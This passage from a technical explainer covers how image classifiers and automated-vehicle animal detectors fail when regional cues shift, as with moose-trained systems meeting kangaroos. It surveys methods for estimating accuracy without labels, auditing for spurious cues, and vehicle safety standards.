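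A small dog can also appear too late for any system to stop the car in time. At 40 km/h, a car that starts braking within a tenth of a second still needs about 10 m to stop. If the dog runs out from behind a parked car 6 m ahead, even perfect recognition won't prevent the collision.

The car may also have recognised an animal correctly but not braked hard enough. Its software has to weigh the risk to the animal against the risk that a vehicle behind will hit the car. Human drivers face a similar choice, and Australia's National Roads and Motorists' Association advises them to brake for a kangaroo but not to swerve.

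News reports rarely contain enough information to choose between these explanations, but the car's own recordings often would.

| Possible cause | Pattern in the recordings |
|---|---|
| Regional cue | The car tracked a visible animal but got its distance or identity wrong, and makes the same error with similar animals elsewhere |
| Poor visibility | The car detected the animal late, but detects the same kind of animal early in good light |
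| Small or hidden target | The sensors picked up little or nothing until the animal was very close |
| Driving decision | The identity and distance were right and there was time to stop, but the car didn't brake enough |

The first row requires more than one recording. A single wrong distance could come from a slope or a badly aligned camera, so an investigator would also have to find the same error in other encounters with that kind of animal and show that it does not occur in the region where the system was trained.

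### What crash data leave out

Companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Tesla has used confidentiality provisions to limit what the public learns about its crashes, according to Fortune (2026). Readers can't tell why a car failed to stop without a description of what happened, even if they may be able to count the crashes.

Ordinary crash statistics are a poor basis for comparison because they mostly include collisions that harmed people or vehicles. In explaining how it calculates a national average, Tesla describes the main US sources, one each for police-recorded crashes, crashes in which a passenger vehicle had to be towed, and fatal crashes. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. If a driver runs over a cat and continues in an undamaged car, the collision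 usually won't appear in any of these sources.

Tesla's own counts may have a similar gap. Its European filing gives airbag deployments as an example of a severe collision and near-deployments as an example of a minor one. If the Australian figures use the same measure, they would include a heavy impact with a large kangaroo but leave out a collision with a wallaby or a dog.

Fortune reports that Waymo's cars drove more than 127 million miles with 80% fewer injury-causing crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but those figures don't count pet deaths. A rate based on known pet deaths per mile would be unreliable because it would include only the deaths that someone noticed and reported, and there is no good comparable figure for human drivers. People are probably also more likely to report a pet's death when the car has no driver, which would make Waymo look worse.

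Even a complete count of failures would have to cover a great many miles to give a reliable rate. At the New South Wales hearing, the committee's chair cited a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The figure follows from the rule that if an event hasn't happened in n miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 275 million miles, that upper limit is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the rate for human drivers in the United States.

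The same rule applies to kangaroos, but only kilometres driven where a car could meet one count. Suppose that 2% of the driving with Tesla's system in its first year, or 3.2 million km, took place on country roads at dawn or dusk. If the cars hit no kangaroos there, the true rate could still be as high as one collision per 1.1 million km. If human drivers on the same roads hit one every 2 million km, the system could still be almost twice as likely as a human driver to hit a kangaroo, despite having hit none so far.

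## Predicting accuracy at a new site from unlabelled images

A car has to travel a very long way before its crash record gives a useful rate of kangaroo collisions, but a camera trap at a new site can take thousands of pictures in its first month. Several methods try to estimate a classifier's accuracy on such pictures before anyone pays to label them. They use the trained classifier, some labelled pictures not used in training from the old sites, and the unlabelled pictures from the new site.

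### Average confidence

A classifier gives each species a probability, and the highest of these is called its confidence. The simplest method predicts accuracy by averaging the confidence over the new pictures. If the confidences for four pictures are 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the predicted accuracy is their average, 75%.

Average confidence predicts accuracy at a new site only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Many networks are overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all the scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. The developer picks the number that makes confidence match accuracy at the old sites, but the match may not hold at a new one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) reports that on a satellite-image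 task, average confidence missed the true accuracy by 33.5 points without temperature scaling and by 12.8 points with it.

A variant called difference of confidence subtracts the drop in average confidence from the accuracy at the old sites. If accuracy at the old sites is 90%, and average confidence falls from 95% there to 85% at the new site, the predicted accuracy at the new site is 80%.

### Thresholded confidence

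Garg and colleagues proposed predicting accuracy from the share of pictures with low confidence. For example, a classifier might get 100 of 1,000 labelled pictures from the old site wrong, an error of 10%. The developer sets a confidence threshold that 100 of those pictures fall below, such as 0.62. If 500 of 2,000 unlabelled pictures from the new site, or 25%, also fall below 0.62, the predicted accuracy there is 75%.

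The number of old-site pictures below the threshold has to match the number that the classifier got wrong, but the two sets of 100 can contain different pictures. A mistake above the threshold offsets a correct answer below it. The method assumes that these two cases will also be equally common at the new site.

In Garg and colleagues' tests, this method was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, and on the satellite task its prediction was off by 2.7 points. It did worse when the labels stayed the same but covered kinds that were not in the training data. On a set of 17 broad classes of living things, the average error in predicted accuracy was 4.2 points when the kinds within each class were the same as in training and 11.4 points when they were new. The same problem could arise when a classifier with a single label for deer is used in a country with different deer.

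A regional cue can cause a much larger error. Suppose 40% of the new pictures show bobcats in front of the kind of scrub that appeared with coyotes at the old sites, and the classifier labels them all "coyote" with 95% confidence. None of these pictures falls below the 0.62 threshold. If another 25% of the pictures do, and the classifier makes the same number of other mistakes, the method still predicts 75% accuracy, but the true accuracy is 35%. In the Japanese test, a classifier made confident mistakes like these when it labelled hares and boar as sika deer.

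### When confidence falls along with the cue

Thresholded confidence can sometimes track the change in accuracy when a cue fails. Garg and colleagues proved this for a simplified case from Nagarajan and colleagues, in which shape always matches the label but the background sometimes doesn't.

Suppose the evidence from shape is spread evenly between 1 and 9, and the background adds 3 when it fits the species and subtracts 3 when it is misleading. The classifier is wrong when the total is below zero, and its confidence rises with the total's distance from zero. With a misleading background, totals run from −2 to 6, so the classifier gets a quarter of those pictures wrong. If 10% of old-site pictures have a misleading background, the error rate at the old site is 2.5%. The method requires the same share of pictures to fall below the confidence threshold, so the threshold is set at a distance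 of 1 from zero.

| Site | Misleading backgrounds | Evidence from shape | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sites | 10% | 1 to 9 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| New site, background often misleads | 60% | 1 to 9 | 85% | 85% |
| New site, animals also harder to see | 60% | 1 to 3 | 40% | 70% |

In the second row, the prediction is right because mistakes happen only when shape and background conflict, and conflict also lowers confidence. In the third row, shape is too weak to outweigh a misleading background, so the model gets all pictures with misleading backgrounds wrong. Only half of those pictures have totals close enough to zero to count as low confidence. Garg and colleagues note that narrowing the range of the shape evidence makes the method overestimate accuracy. Distant or blurred animals at a new site could have this effect.

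### Why every method needs an assumption

Unlabelled pictures show what the new site looks like, but not which species goes with which kind of picture. Garg and colleagues proved that, for an arbitrary classifier, the old-site data and the unlabelled pictures determine its accuracy at the new site only if they also determine the probability of each species given each picture there. Anyone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier for the new site. So no method can predict accuracy under every kind of shift.

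Suppose that half the animals at the old site are coyotes and half are bobcats, and that 80% of the coyotes and 10% of the bobcats look grey. Then 45% of the pictures show a grey animal, and a classifier that calls every grey animal a coyote and every other animal a bobcat is right 85% of the time. At the new site, 66% of the pictures show a grey animal. Coyotes could now make up 80% of the animals, with the same share of each species looking grey as before, in which case the accuracy is 82%. Or grey animals could be more common, with grey and non-grey animals each as likely to be coyotes as before, in which case it is 86.5%. A method that uses only the old data and the new unlabelled pictures gives the same estimate in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

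### Comparing many classifiers

Other methods use a whole set of classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* plotted each classifier's score on familiar data against its score on shifted data. For many kinds of shift, the points lay close to a straight line after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With Φ⁻¹ for the transform, the line is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

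A developer who knew the line's coefficients, a and b, could predict accuracy at the new site from accuracy at the old ones. On the satellite task, the line accounted for 98% of the variation between classifiers. On iWildCam, scored by macro-F1, pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch followed different lines. The line for the 66 networks pretrained on ImageNet accounted for 88% of the variation, and the line for the 63 trained from scratch accounted for 54%.

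The link between scores at old and new sites also depended on how the old-site test set was built. In an earlier version of iWildCam, frames from the same burst could end up in both the training set and the old-site test set. The link was much weaker in that version, and pretrained networks with similarly high scores at the old cameras had widely different scores at new ones.

*Accuracy on the Line* explains the line with a model in which the shift moves the data in a random direction, unrelated to anything the classifiers learned. The model doesn't describe the reversal of a cue that some classifiers rely on and others ignore, so there is theoretical reason to expect the line to fail for regional cues. In the earlier example with two backgrounds, the classifier that used the background was better at home and far worse in the other region. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on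 the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the two accuracies negatively correlated. Camera-trap labels can be noisy, as some of iWildCam's are.

### Agreement between classifiers

Finding a and b directly would require labels from the new site. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found another way to estimate them for neural networks. They measured how often each pair of networks gave the same answer, first on old-site pictures and then on new ones. When accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the agreement line and use it to predict each network's new-site accuracy from its old-site accuracy. A more refined version also uses how often each network agrees with each of the others at the new site.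 This version needs at least three networks, but they can be copies saved at different points in one training run.

On iWildCam, the two lines didn't match. The accuracy line had a slope of 0.700 and an intercept of −0.037, while the agreement line had a slope of 0.411 and an intercept of −0.094. For a network with 80% accuracy at the old cameras, the accuracy line gives 71% at the new ones and the agreement line gives 60%.

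A developer could have known not to trust the prediction, because the agreement points were too scattered. The line accounted for only 42% of their variation, compared with more than 99% on the satellite task. Confidence-based methods have no such check. The check can still fail, because networks that share a regional cue can agree with each other and all be wrong.

Baek and colleagues also compared the methods on the same networks. The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy, in percentage points.

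| Method | iWildCam | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 4.46 | 2.89 |
| Agreement line, refined version | 4.95 | 1.30 |
| Difference of confidence | 5.02 | 2.60 |
| Agreement line, simple version | 6.01 | 1.44 |
| Agreement used directly as accuracy | 7.35 | 8.99 |
| Thresholded confidence | 12.12 | 1.53 |

Thresholded confidence was among the best methods on satellite images and the worst on camera traps. Baek and colleagues observed that it generally does badly for networks with low accuracy, which may be part of the reason. Average confidence narrowly beat the other methods on iWildCam, but this is weak evidence in its favour because they reported the better of its results with and without temperature scaling, a choice that a user without labels couldn't make. On the satellite task, the error of average confidence was 2.9 points with their networks and 12.8 with the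 one that Garg and colleagues used.

Even the smallest of these errors is large compared with the drop in accuracy the methods are supposed to predict. For the ordinary network in *WILDS*, predicting no change would have been off by only 4.1 points.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

All the methods above rely on networks trained on the same old sites, so they may make the same mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a foundation model to check the classifier's predictions. They rescale the foundation model's confidence to match the classifier's, then average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. A score measures how well the classifier's prediction fits this average, and a threshold set on old-site data converts the scores into a predicted error.

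If the classifier gives "coyote" 95% and the foundation model gives "bobcat" 70%, the weighted average gives coyote about 67%, and the score is 0.66. If both models give coyote 95%, the score is 0.91. A confident mistake can therefore fall below the threshold, as long as the foundation model doesn't make it too. CLIP, which gave the best results, also uses backgrounds to some extent, so it may repeat some of the classifier's mistakes.

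The average error across the tests was 6.53 points with CLIP and 7.32 with another foundation model, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method. The tests included no camera-trap images, and the method assumes that the list of species stays the same. A project could try BioCLIP 2 as the second model, since it covers far more species.

Other recent work looks for better signals in the classifier's own output. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines confidence with how widely the predictions spread across the classes, and *ALSA* (2025) uses the network's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. *STAMP* (2026) aims to predict performance without any images from the new site. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses iWildCam for a related problem, in which the model returns a set of possible species that must include the right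 one at a guaranteed rate. Garg and colleagues' result applies to any estimate of accuracy made without new labels, so newer methods also need an assumption about the shift.

### Confidence at 546 cameras

Confidence is a rough guide for a user deciding whether a foundation model is good enough for a particular camera. Jeon and colleagues used StreamTrap, their benchmark of single cameras, to compare BioCLIP 2's average confidence on each camera's pictures with its zero-shot accuracy there. The correlation was moderate, and many cameras were far from the trend.

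Some of the scatter may come from the species lists. With two species on the list, confidence can't be below 50%, but with 20 it can be as low as 5%. Confidence will therefore tend to be higher for cameras with short lists, whatever the model's accuracy.

Jeon and colleagues also tested simple rules for deciding whether to retrain a model on the latest month's pictures. One rule was to retrain when the model's confidence on those pictures was low. Another was to retrain when the pictures were unlike the earlier labelled ones, measured by their distance in CLIP's feature space from the average picture of the nearest species. Retraining helped in half of the test cases and hurt in the other half, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. These two rules were right 47 to 48% of the time.

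| How to decide | Average accuracy in the next period |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | 75.9% |
| Distance from earlier pictures | 76.4% |
| Random choice | 77.4% |
| Always the right choice | 87.8% |

Always retraining would have averaged about 77.5%, so neither rule was worth using. The task is harder than estimating current accuracy because it also depends on next month's pictures. Jeon and colleagues didn't try thresholded confidence or agreement between models, which might do better.

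### Labelling a small random sample

The alternative is to label some of the new pictures. If a developer labels n independent pictures and the classifier gets a share p of them right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Labelled pictures | Margin at 75% accuracy | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.5 points | ±9.8 points |
| 400 | ±4.2 points | ±4.9 points |

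Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) gives the same rate for any distribution of data, so the number of labels needed doesn't depend on how unusual the new site is.

These margins aren't directly comparable with the average errors in the iWildCam table, because a sample's average error is only about 40% of its 95% margin. At 75% accuracy, the estimate from 100 labelled pictures is off by about 3.5 points on average, a smaller error than any label-free method had on iWildCam. About 60 labelled pictures, which a person could label in minutes, would estimate accuracy there as well as average confidence does, and about eight would match thresholded confidence.

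The pictures have to be independent, however. If a classifier gets one frame of a burst right, it will probably get the others right too. For bursts of m frames, the number of independent pictures that n frames are worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two frames of a burst in whether the classifier is right. With 400 frames in bursts of five and a correlation of 0.8, the sample is worth about 95 independent pictures, and the margin at 75% accuracy grows from 4.2 points to 8.7. Labelling one frame from each of 400 bursts avoids this.

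*Accuracy on the Line* showed a similar effect with test sets of 10,000 pictures made by altering a small number of originals. The link between old and new accuracy was weak with only one or two originals per class but strong with hundreds, so a large test set of near-copies behaves like a small one.

Pictures from one camera also share a view and a set of resident animals, which matters if the developer wants to estimate accuracy across a whole region. Suppose accuracy averages 75% but varies between cameras with a standard deviation of 15 points. Labelling 400 pictures gives a margin of error of about 15 points if 100 come from each of four cameras, but about 6 points if ten come from each of 40.

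A random sample can also contain too few pictures of a rare species to estimate how often the classifier recognises it. If red squirrels appear in 1% of the pictures, a sample of 400 will contain about four. Even the full iWildCam test set has ten or fewer pictures of many species.

Accuracy estimates from unlabelled images can still help a project decide which cameras' images to label first. A project with 500 new cameras could start with those where the classifier is least confident, then add a random selection of the others to catch confident mistakes. If the method predicts 75% accuracy at a camera but a labelled sample gives 45%, the gap suggests that the classifier is often confidently wrong there.

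These methods estimate how much accuracy falls, but they don't identify the cue that failed. A fall to 75% could come from dark pictures, a species missing from the model's label list, or scrub that now appears with bobcats, and each would need a different repair. With a labelled sample, the developer can examine the mistakes. If most are bobcats in front of scrub, the developer has reason to suspect the scrub, though confirming this would take an experiment.

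## Finding regional cues before deployment

A labelled sample from a new region can show that a model is failing there, but by then the cameras may be running or the car may be on sale. Before deployment, developers can audit the trained model for cues that seem unreliable, or calculate how badly it would do if a chosen cue weakened. Vehicle makers can also compare their system's assumptions with what people know about the animals in a new market. Most of the audits can find a cue only if it varies in the images the developer already has. This is a serious limit for hopping kangaroos, because those images may not show any animal that moves that way.

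### Leaving out one region at a time

A developer with images from five regions can train five models, each leaving out a different region, and test each model on the region it left out. Inoshita and colleagues used this design to compare three regions of Japan. They needed their second test, within Wakayama, to check whether the low scores there simply came from harder pictures.

The lowest score gives a rough idea of how bad the next region might be. If the new region is like a random draw from the same pool as the k regions tested, the chance that it scores lower than all of them is about 1/(k + 1). That is 25% for three regions and 5% for 19. Few projects test 19 regions, and companies don't choose new markets at random.

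The developer can't identify the cue from the scores alone, but can narrow it down with further runs. They can convert every picture to greyscale, or sample the images so that each region has the same species mix, and repeat the test. If the gap in scores between regions shrinks, the difference the developer removed was probably part of the cause.

Testing a detector on a region left out of training cannot reveal a cue that holds in every region of the data. Suppose the data show moose in Sweden, cattle in India and camels in Oman, all walking. The detector may rely on the animals' feet touching the ground, but leaving out any one country would not expose this, because none of the images show an animal with its feet off the ground.

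### Searching the errors for a pattern

If a classifier has made a few hundred mistakes on labelled pictures, software can sort them into groups and suggest what each group has in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does this in three steps. It uses CLIP to turn each picture into a vector, then groups pictures with similar vectors, true labels and predictions. One group might be bobcats photographed in front of scrub and misclassified as coyotes. To describe that group, it averages the vectors, subtracts the average for bobcats in general, and picks the phrase whose vector best matches what remains, which should be something like "scrub".

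To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Each case included a model that did badly on a known group, because the group was rare, its labels were often wrong, or the model relied on a misleading correlation. Domino found 36% of the groups, and earlier methods found at most 23%. For photographs with a misleading correlation, its first description of the group was right 41% of the time.

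A much simpler method beat Domino's grouping step on misleading correlations, which include regional cues. It groups pictures only by true label and prediction, so all the bobcats misclassified as coyotes end up together. A camera-trap project can do this without special software and then look through that group for a shared background.

Both methods need the model to make mistakes. Domino assumes that the labelled pictures come from the same source as the training data. If scrub appeared with coyotes at every camera, a model that relied on scrub would make few errors, leaving almost nothing to group. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs can give developers a false sense of security.

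*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to detectors, whose mistakes concern particular objects rather than whole pictures. A language model lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and the method draws more from captions of the test images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises. On average, 73% of the ten best matches for each known group were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. These figures probably overstate how well all the methods work, because the researchers replaced the detectors' other mistakes with correct answers before the test.

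Conditions that the language model proposed from general knowledge scored 62% on their own, while those drawn from the images scored 21%. This is encouraging for finding regional cues, because a language model could propose "animal in mid-jump" for a detector trained only on walking moose. But the method couldn't confirm that the detector fails on jumping animals without test pictures of them, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test data's coverage limits what it can find.

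*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) ties the explanation more closely to the model. Its method needs a classifier that first predicts a set of named concepts, such as "tufted ears", and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. Switching a concept on or off and measuring how the answer changes shows whether the classifier relies on it. However, someone has to supply the list of concepts or generate it beforehand. If scrub isn't on the list, it can still cause errors by raising the classifier's score for tufted ears, and the explanation will attribute those errors to the ears.

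### Searching without errors

A model can depend on a cue that hasn't yet caused any mistakes. *SpurLens* (2025) uses GPT-4 to suggest 32 potentially misleading cues for each of 100 kinds of object, then measures how accuracy changes when each cue is present. For American alligators, Llama 3.2's largest accuracy gap was 24.7 points, between images with and without lily pads.

Picking the largest of many accuracy gaps exaggerates its size. If each comparison uses 50 pictures with the cue and 50 without, and accuracy is about 90%, the largest of 32 gaps would be around 12 points by chance. The gap for lily pads is well above that level, but the 10-point gap that *SpurLens* reports for nets and tench, a kind of fish, is below it. Pictures without lily pads might also be harder for some other reason, as in CounterAnimal.

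*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for a model's associations without using labels or examples of the model's mistakes. A model such as CLIP ranks pictures of one kind of thing by how well they match a phrase. A captioning model lists what each picture contains, and the method compares the contents of the best matches with those of the whole set. If palms appear in 50% of the best matches for "porcupine" but in only 20% of all the porcupine pictures, the ranking model seems to associate palms with porcupines.

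Captioning mistakes shrink this difference but don't normally reverse it. If the captioner reports palms in a share α of the pictures that have them and a share β of those that don't, the expected result is

measured difference = (α − β) × true difference.

With α at 80% and β at 10%, the 30-point difference shrinks to 21 points.

Parent and colleagues tested whether associations found in one set of face pictures also appeared in another, and 14 of 15 had the same direction in both. This suggests that the associations belong to the model and not just to one dataset, but it doesn't show that they cause errors. The method also can't detect a cue that is always present. If all the porcupine pictures contained palms, for example, the difference would be zero.

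### Labelling what a network responds to

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, had people judge whether a network's internal features belonged to the object or its surroundings. The features came from the 2,048 units just before the output of a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. For each class, Singla and Feizi chose the five units that contributed most to the class's score, measuring each unit's contribution as its average response times its weight.

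Five workers then looked at each unit. They saw the five pictures that triggered it most strongly, each with a heat map and an altered version that exaggerated whatever the unit responded to. They decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer became the label.

The workers judged that the unit focused on something outside the main object in 160 of the 1,160 pairs of class and unit. These 160 pairs came from 93 of the 232 classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* extended the work to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 630 such pairs out of 5,000.

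The labels can guide tests of other networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of a set of drake pictures. Adding noise to any region labelled as surroundings, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. A search for errors could easily miss this dependence on surroundings because the network misclassified so few drakes.

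Nobody has a complete list of the misleading cues in ImageNet, so the share that the study found is unknown. The labels were consistent, in that for 95% of the units labelled as surroundings, the heat maps highlighted the same thing across a larger set of 65 pictures. The method probably missed many cues, because it covered only five units per class, and the fourth and fifth were labelled as surroundings more often than the first three. Singla and Feizi also note that it may miss cues that a heat map can't show.

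Knowing whether a cue belongs to the animal or the background is not enough to tell whether it is regional. Water is part of the background, but it may accompany drakes almost everywhere. Foot height would count as part of the animal, although its link to distance fails for a hopping kangaroo. To find regional cues, a developer would also have to check whether each unit's link to the right answer changes between sites.

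Newer systems can automate the labelling, which makes it practical to label far more features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 the 25 pictures that trigger a feature most strongly and has it describe what they share. But if all 25 pictures show deer in snow, the description can't show whether the feature responds to the deer or the snow.

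### Editing test images

The background swaps described earlier test one suspected cue. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates the approach for many kinds of change. The system writes a caption for a picture, and a language model changes one part of the caption, such as the background, an adjective or another object. A filter rejects changes that would alter the right answer. An image generator then edits the picture to match the new caption, and the researchers compare the classifier's results on the original and edited pictures.

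The test covered 15 ImageNet classes known for misleading cues. As a control, the original pictures also went through the generator with their captions unchanged.

| Model | Original | Regenerated, no edit | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNext | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

The control shows that regenerating a picture does almost no harm, but editing one changes more pixels and can leave more flaws. In a check of 50 edited pictures, people judged that the original label still fitted 95% of the time. If the other 5% no longer showed the right object, they could account for up to about 4 of the 5.8 points that ResNet-50 lost. The results are therefore more useful for finding suspicious cues than for measuring their effect.

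One such cue was the breed of dog in pictures of dog sleds. Changing huskies to schnauzers made ResNet-50 misclassify the sled. Another was the background colour in pictures of howler monkeys, a cue that an existing dataset had already suggested. Prabhu and colleagues didn't plant known cues in a model, so their work has no success rate to compare with Domino's 36%.

They acknowledge that the method can miss changes that are hard to put into words. It can also miss details too ordinary to appear in captions. A caption is unlikely to mention that a moose has its feet on the ground, so the language model would have no such phrase to change.

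Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) get around this in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* by also moving and resizing objects, then filling the gaps with generated background. They tested segmentation models, which assign a class to each pixel, and found that newer models with much broader training were no more robust to changes in size and position than older ones. The same kind of edit could test whether a car's distance estimate depends on the height of an animal's feet.

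Pictures of unusual bodies and postures are harder to produce. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports difficulty getting clear results when editing pictures to change the number of legs on an animal. It also regenerated ordinary pictures with the same image model, which helps separate the effect of the changed leg count from that of the generator's style. A test with generated pictures of hopping kangaroos would need a similar control.

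### Calculating a worst case

A developer who suspects a particular cue can estimate, without collecting new data, how much harm it could do. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) do this in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* by searching a labelled test set for the part where the model does worst. The user chooses which variables may change, which must keep the same distribution, and what share p of the test set to keep. In a selection diagram, the variables that may change are the ones S points to.

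Let z be the species, which stays fixed, and w the background, which may change. Let μ(w, z) be the model's error rate for that combination and h(w, z) the share of those pictures to keep. The worst-case error is

the maximum over h of (1/p) × average of h(w, z) μ(w, z),

where h must keep the same share p of each species' pictures. Without that condition, the method might simply select whichever species is harder to recognise, which would mix a change of background with a change in species mix.

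Suppose the test set is half coyotes and half bobcats. For each species, 90% of the pictures have its usual background and an error rate of 5%. The other 10% have the other species' background and an error rate of 60%.

| Share of test set kept | Pictures with the unusual background | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 16% |
| 20% | 50% | 32.5% |
| About 11% | 90% | 54.5% |

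In the last row, the link between background and species has reversed. The classifier is then wrong more than half the time, although its error on the full test set is only 10.5%.

Only 100 of the 1,000 pictures have the unusual background, so the estimated 60% error rate has a margin of about 10 points. If no picture had that background, the method couldn't estimate the error at all. Similarly, Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that emergency department records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some things happen there that never happen in an emergency department.

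The researchers tested the method with data from two hospitals and a model that diagnoses sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors ordered a lab test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at the second. Among groups of first-hospital patients with a 23% testing rate, the one on which the model did worst contained 39% of the patients in that hospital's data. The model's estimated accuracy for that group was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is good evidence that the calculation can be informative, but the test compared only two similar hospitals, and the researchers knew which variable differed.

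A complete reversal may also be too pessimistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) searches for the worst combination of limited changes in chosen probabilities. In an example with faces, one change raises the share of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9%. A camera-trap developer could similarly allow the share of coyotes in front of scrub to fall from 90% to as low as 70%, if surveys suggest it would fall no further.

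### Animals in vehicle safety standards

Knowledge from outside the dataset can reveal a cue that never varied in it. Vehicle engineers have a formal way to use such knowledge, which begins with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work.

An automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed to drive in. ISO 34503, an international standard for describing an ODD, divides these conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. A country road belongs to the scenery, dusk to the environmental conditions, and a moving animal most naturally to the dynamic elements. An entry that just says "animals" isn't much use for finding regional cues, because it covers both moose and kangaroos. A more useful entry would give the species, their range of sizes, how they move and when they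 are near roads.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It uses the term "triggering condition" for a condition in a driving scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction by the system. If a car estimates an animal's distance by assuming its feet are on the ground, a hop is the triggering condition, that assumption is the system's weakness, and late braking is the hazardous behaviour. The standard aims to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A hopping animal remains an unknown scenario until someone thinks of it or encounters it in testing.

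UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard gives developers long lists of things to consider and calls for measurements that can show later whether the argument still holds. For the ground rule, a developer could count how often an animal's estimated distance jumps by more than 20% between frames while the lidar distance barely changes. A rise in that count after the car enters a new market would be an early warning.

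These standards organise the search for regional cues but don't guarantee that anyone finds them. An engineer can complete a hazard analysis and still omit foot contact because it seems too obvious to write down.

### What EU and UN rules require

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to run a safety management system and present a safety case showing that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the rules give countries a shared method for validating the vehicles.

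UN Regulation 185 governs vehicle approval and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The proposal for a parallel Global Technical Regulation calls for evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, as well as monitoring after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that draft guidance from May 2026 also covers the credibility of simulations. This matters for animal detection because a simulator in which every animal walks would not reveal a problem detecting animals that hop.

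In March 2026, a co-chair of the group drafting the rules said the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A safety case can cover hopping only if someone knows which animals live in the operational design domain (ODD) and how they move. An assessor used to moose might not notice that the evidence includes no animal in mid-air.

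*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The current version dates from 24 March 2026. Under these rules, a manufacturer can exclude a hazard from the operational design domain (ODD) instead of solving it. For example, the European Commission defines automated valet parking as a feature for parking within an ODD, and a system restricted to indoor car parks would have little reason to handle large wild animals. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) provides guidance on the ODD and on testing for approval.

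Both sets of rules concern automated driving, so they wouldn't cover an animal-warning feature in a car with a human driver, such as Volvo's first system, or a system that the driver must supervise, such as Tesla's.

### A moose system for Australian roads

Suppose a company has developed an animal-detection system using recordings of moose and wants to sell it in Australia. Its engineers list the moose traits the system relies on, then compare each one with how kangaroos look and move.

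| Assumption | Moose | Kangaroo | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feet touch the ground | True when it stands or walks | False during part of each hop | Move the animal up in the picture without resizing it | Estimated distance increases |
| Steady gait | Usually walks or trots | Hops and can turn suddenly | Run recorded kangaroo tracks through the tracking software | The software loses the animal or predicts the wrong path |
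| Large body | About 2 m at the shoulder | Often about 1 m when crouching, and 1.5 m or more upright | Measure detection distance for animals of several heights | The car detects the animal too late to stop |
| Four-legged outline | Level back and long legs | Crouches, sits upright or leans forward in a hop | Measure detection separately for each posture | The system misses one posture much more often |

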